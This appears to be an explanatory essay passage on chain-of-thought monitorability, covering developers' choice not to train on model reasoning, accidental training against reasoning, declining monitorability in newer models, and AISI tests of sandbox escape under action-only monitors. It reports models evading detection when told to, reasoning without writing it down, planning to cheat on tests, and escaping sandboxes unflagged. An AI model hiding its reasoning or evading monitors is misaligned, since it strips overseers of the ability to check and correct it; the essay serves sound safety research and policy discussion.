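Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer could reward or penalise these steps like any other text they produce. OpenAI tries not to, so that people and monitoring programs can use the steps to check what the model is doing.

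Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *An Alien Mind* that if training rewards only the outcome, a model has no direct incentive to keep an unwanted aim out of its reasoning. More generally, training against a signal used as a check can make it less informative. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its early model o1-preview from users mainly to avoid pressure to supervise that reasoning, and secondarily to prevent others from training their own models on it.

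The reasoning can be useful without being a complete record. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can also work this out can still follow the calculation. The important quality is monitorability, or how well a monitor can work out some property of the model's behaviour from the evidence available to it. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, called the monitorability of reasoning a "fragile opportunity" for safety.

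In April 2026 Guan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" on the reasoning. This commitment is a little weaker than a complete exclusion because it does not rule out weaker pressure. Pachocki adds that reasoning now mixes with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these, so it is no longer clear where the excluded text begins and ends.

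Developers have also accidentally trained on reasoning they meant to exclude. OpenAI built a system to search past training runs for rewards that had depended on the model's reasoning, and found some, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on monitorability. At Anthropic, the reasoning was exposed to the training signal in about 8 per cent of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as at least the company's second such incident. Developers that exclude a signal therefore need to check their training runs automatically. OpenAI's search is also a good model for companies that exclude users' reactions.

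### How far monitors can still rely on it

In March 2026 OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. By September its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so it doesn't show how often the model would do so in ordinary use. OpenAI thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

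In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. This could mean that Astra behaved better or that the monitor was less sensitive. OpenAI's other alignment tests favour the first explanation, but a weaker check makes the two harder to tell apart.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a similar decline across several developers' models. In its technical report of 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing down any working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student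 about 40 minutes. The previous limit among models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. When a model can do this much reasoning without writing it down, a short, harmless-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence that nothing else influenced the answer.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training, or that had certain architectural changes, could do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects larger and more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

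These findings show that keeping a model's reasoning out of the reward removes only one cause of decline. Another cause is that the model gets better at predicting text, which can happen even if nobody rewards or penalises its reasoning. OpenAI told Mills that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that the company didn't intend this (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

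### The cost of leaving a fault alone

Keeping a signal as a check means not training on it, which would be the most direct way to correct the faults it reveals. If Facebook had used its "worth your time" survey only for evaluation, it would have had a better measure of its feed, but users would have seen more misinformation.

Developers can recover some of this loss by using the check only to find faults, as Zvi Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to do with thumbs ratings. If a model's reasoning shows that it plans to cheat on a programming test, they can repair the test or penalise the cheating itself. But a team that keeps adjusting its training until it sees no faults in the reasoning is still selecting models by their reasoning, much like the team that launches the best of ten.

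A company that has several good signals can train on some and keep the others as checks. Facebook could rank posts by whether people were likely to find them worth their time, and still use its TRIPS survey to ask people whether they had been bullied that week. The case for withholding a signal is stronger when it has no good substitute, as with a model's written reasoning. Pachocki calls monitoring that reasoning OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work.

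Monitoring actions alone is not yet an adequate replacement. In AISI's most weakly protected simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can do, researchers told models to escape while a monitor watched only their actions. 凤凰网 reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model's safeguards were off, and the figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which it refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

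Pachocki hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that read a network's internal activity. Developers would have the same reason to keep those monitors' scores out of the reward.
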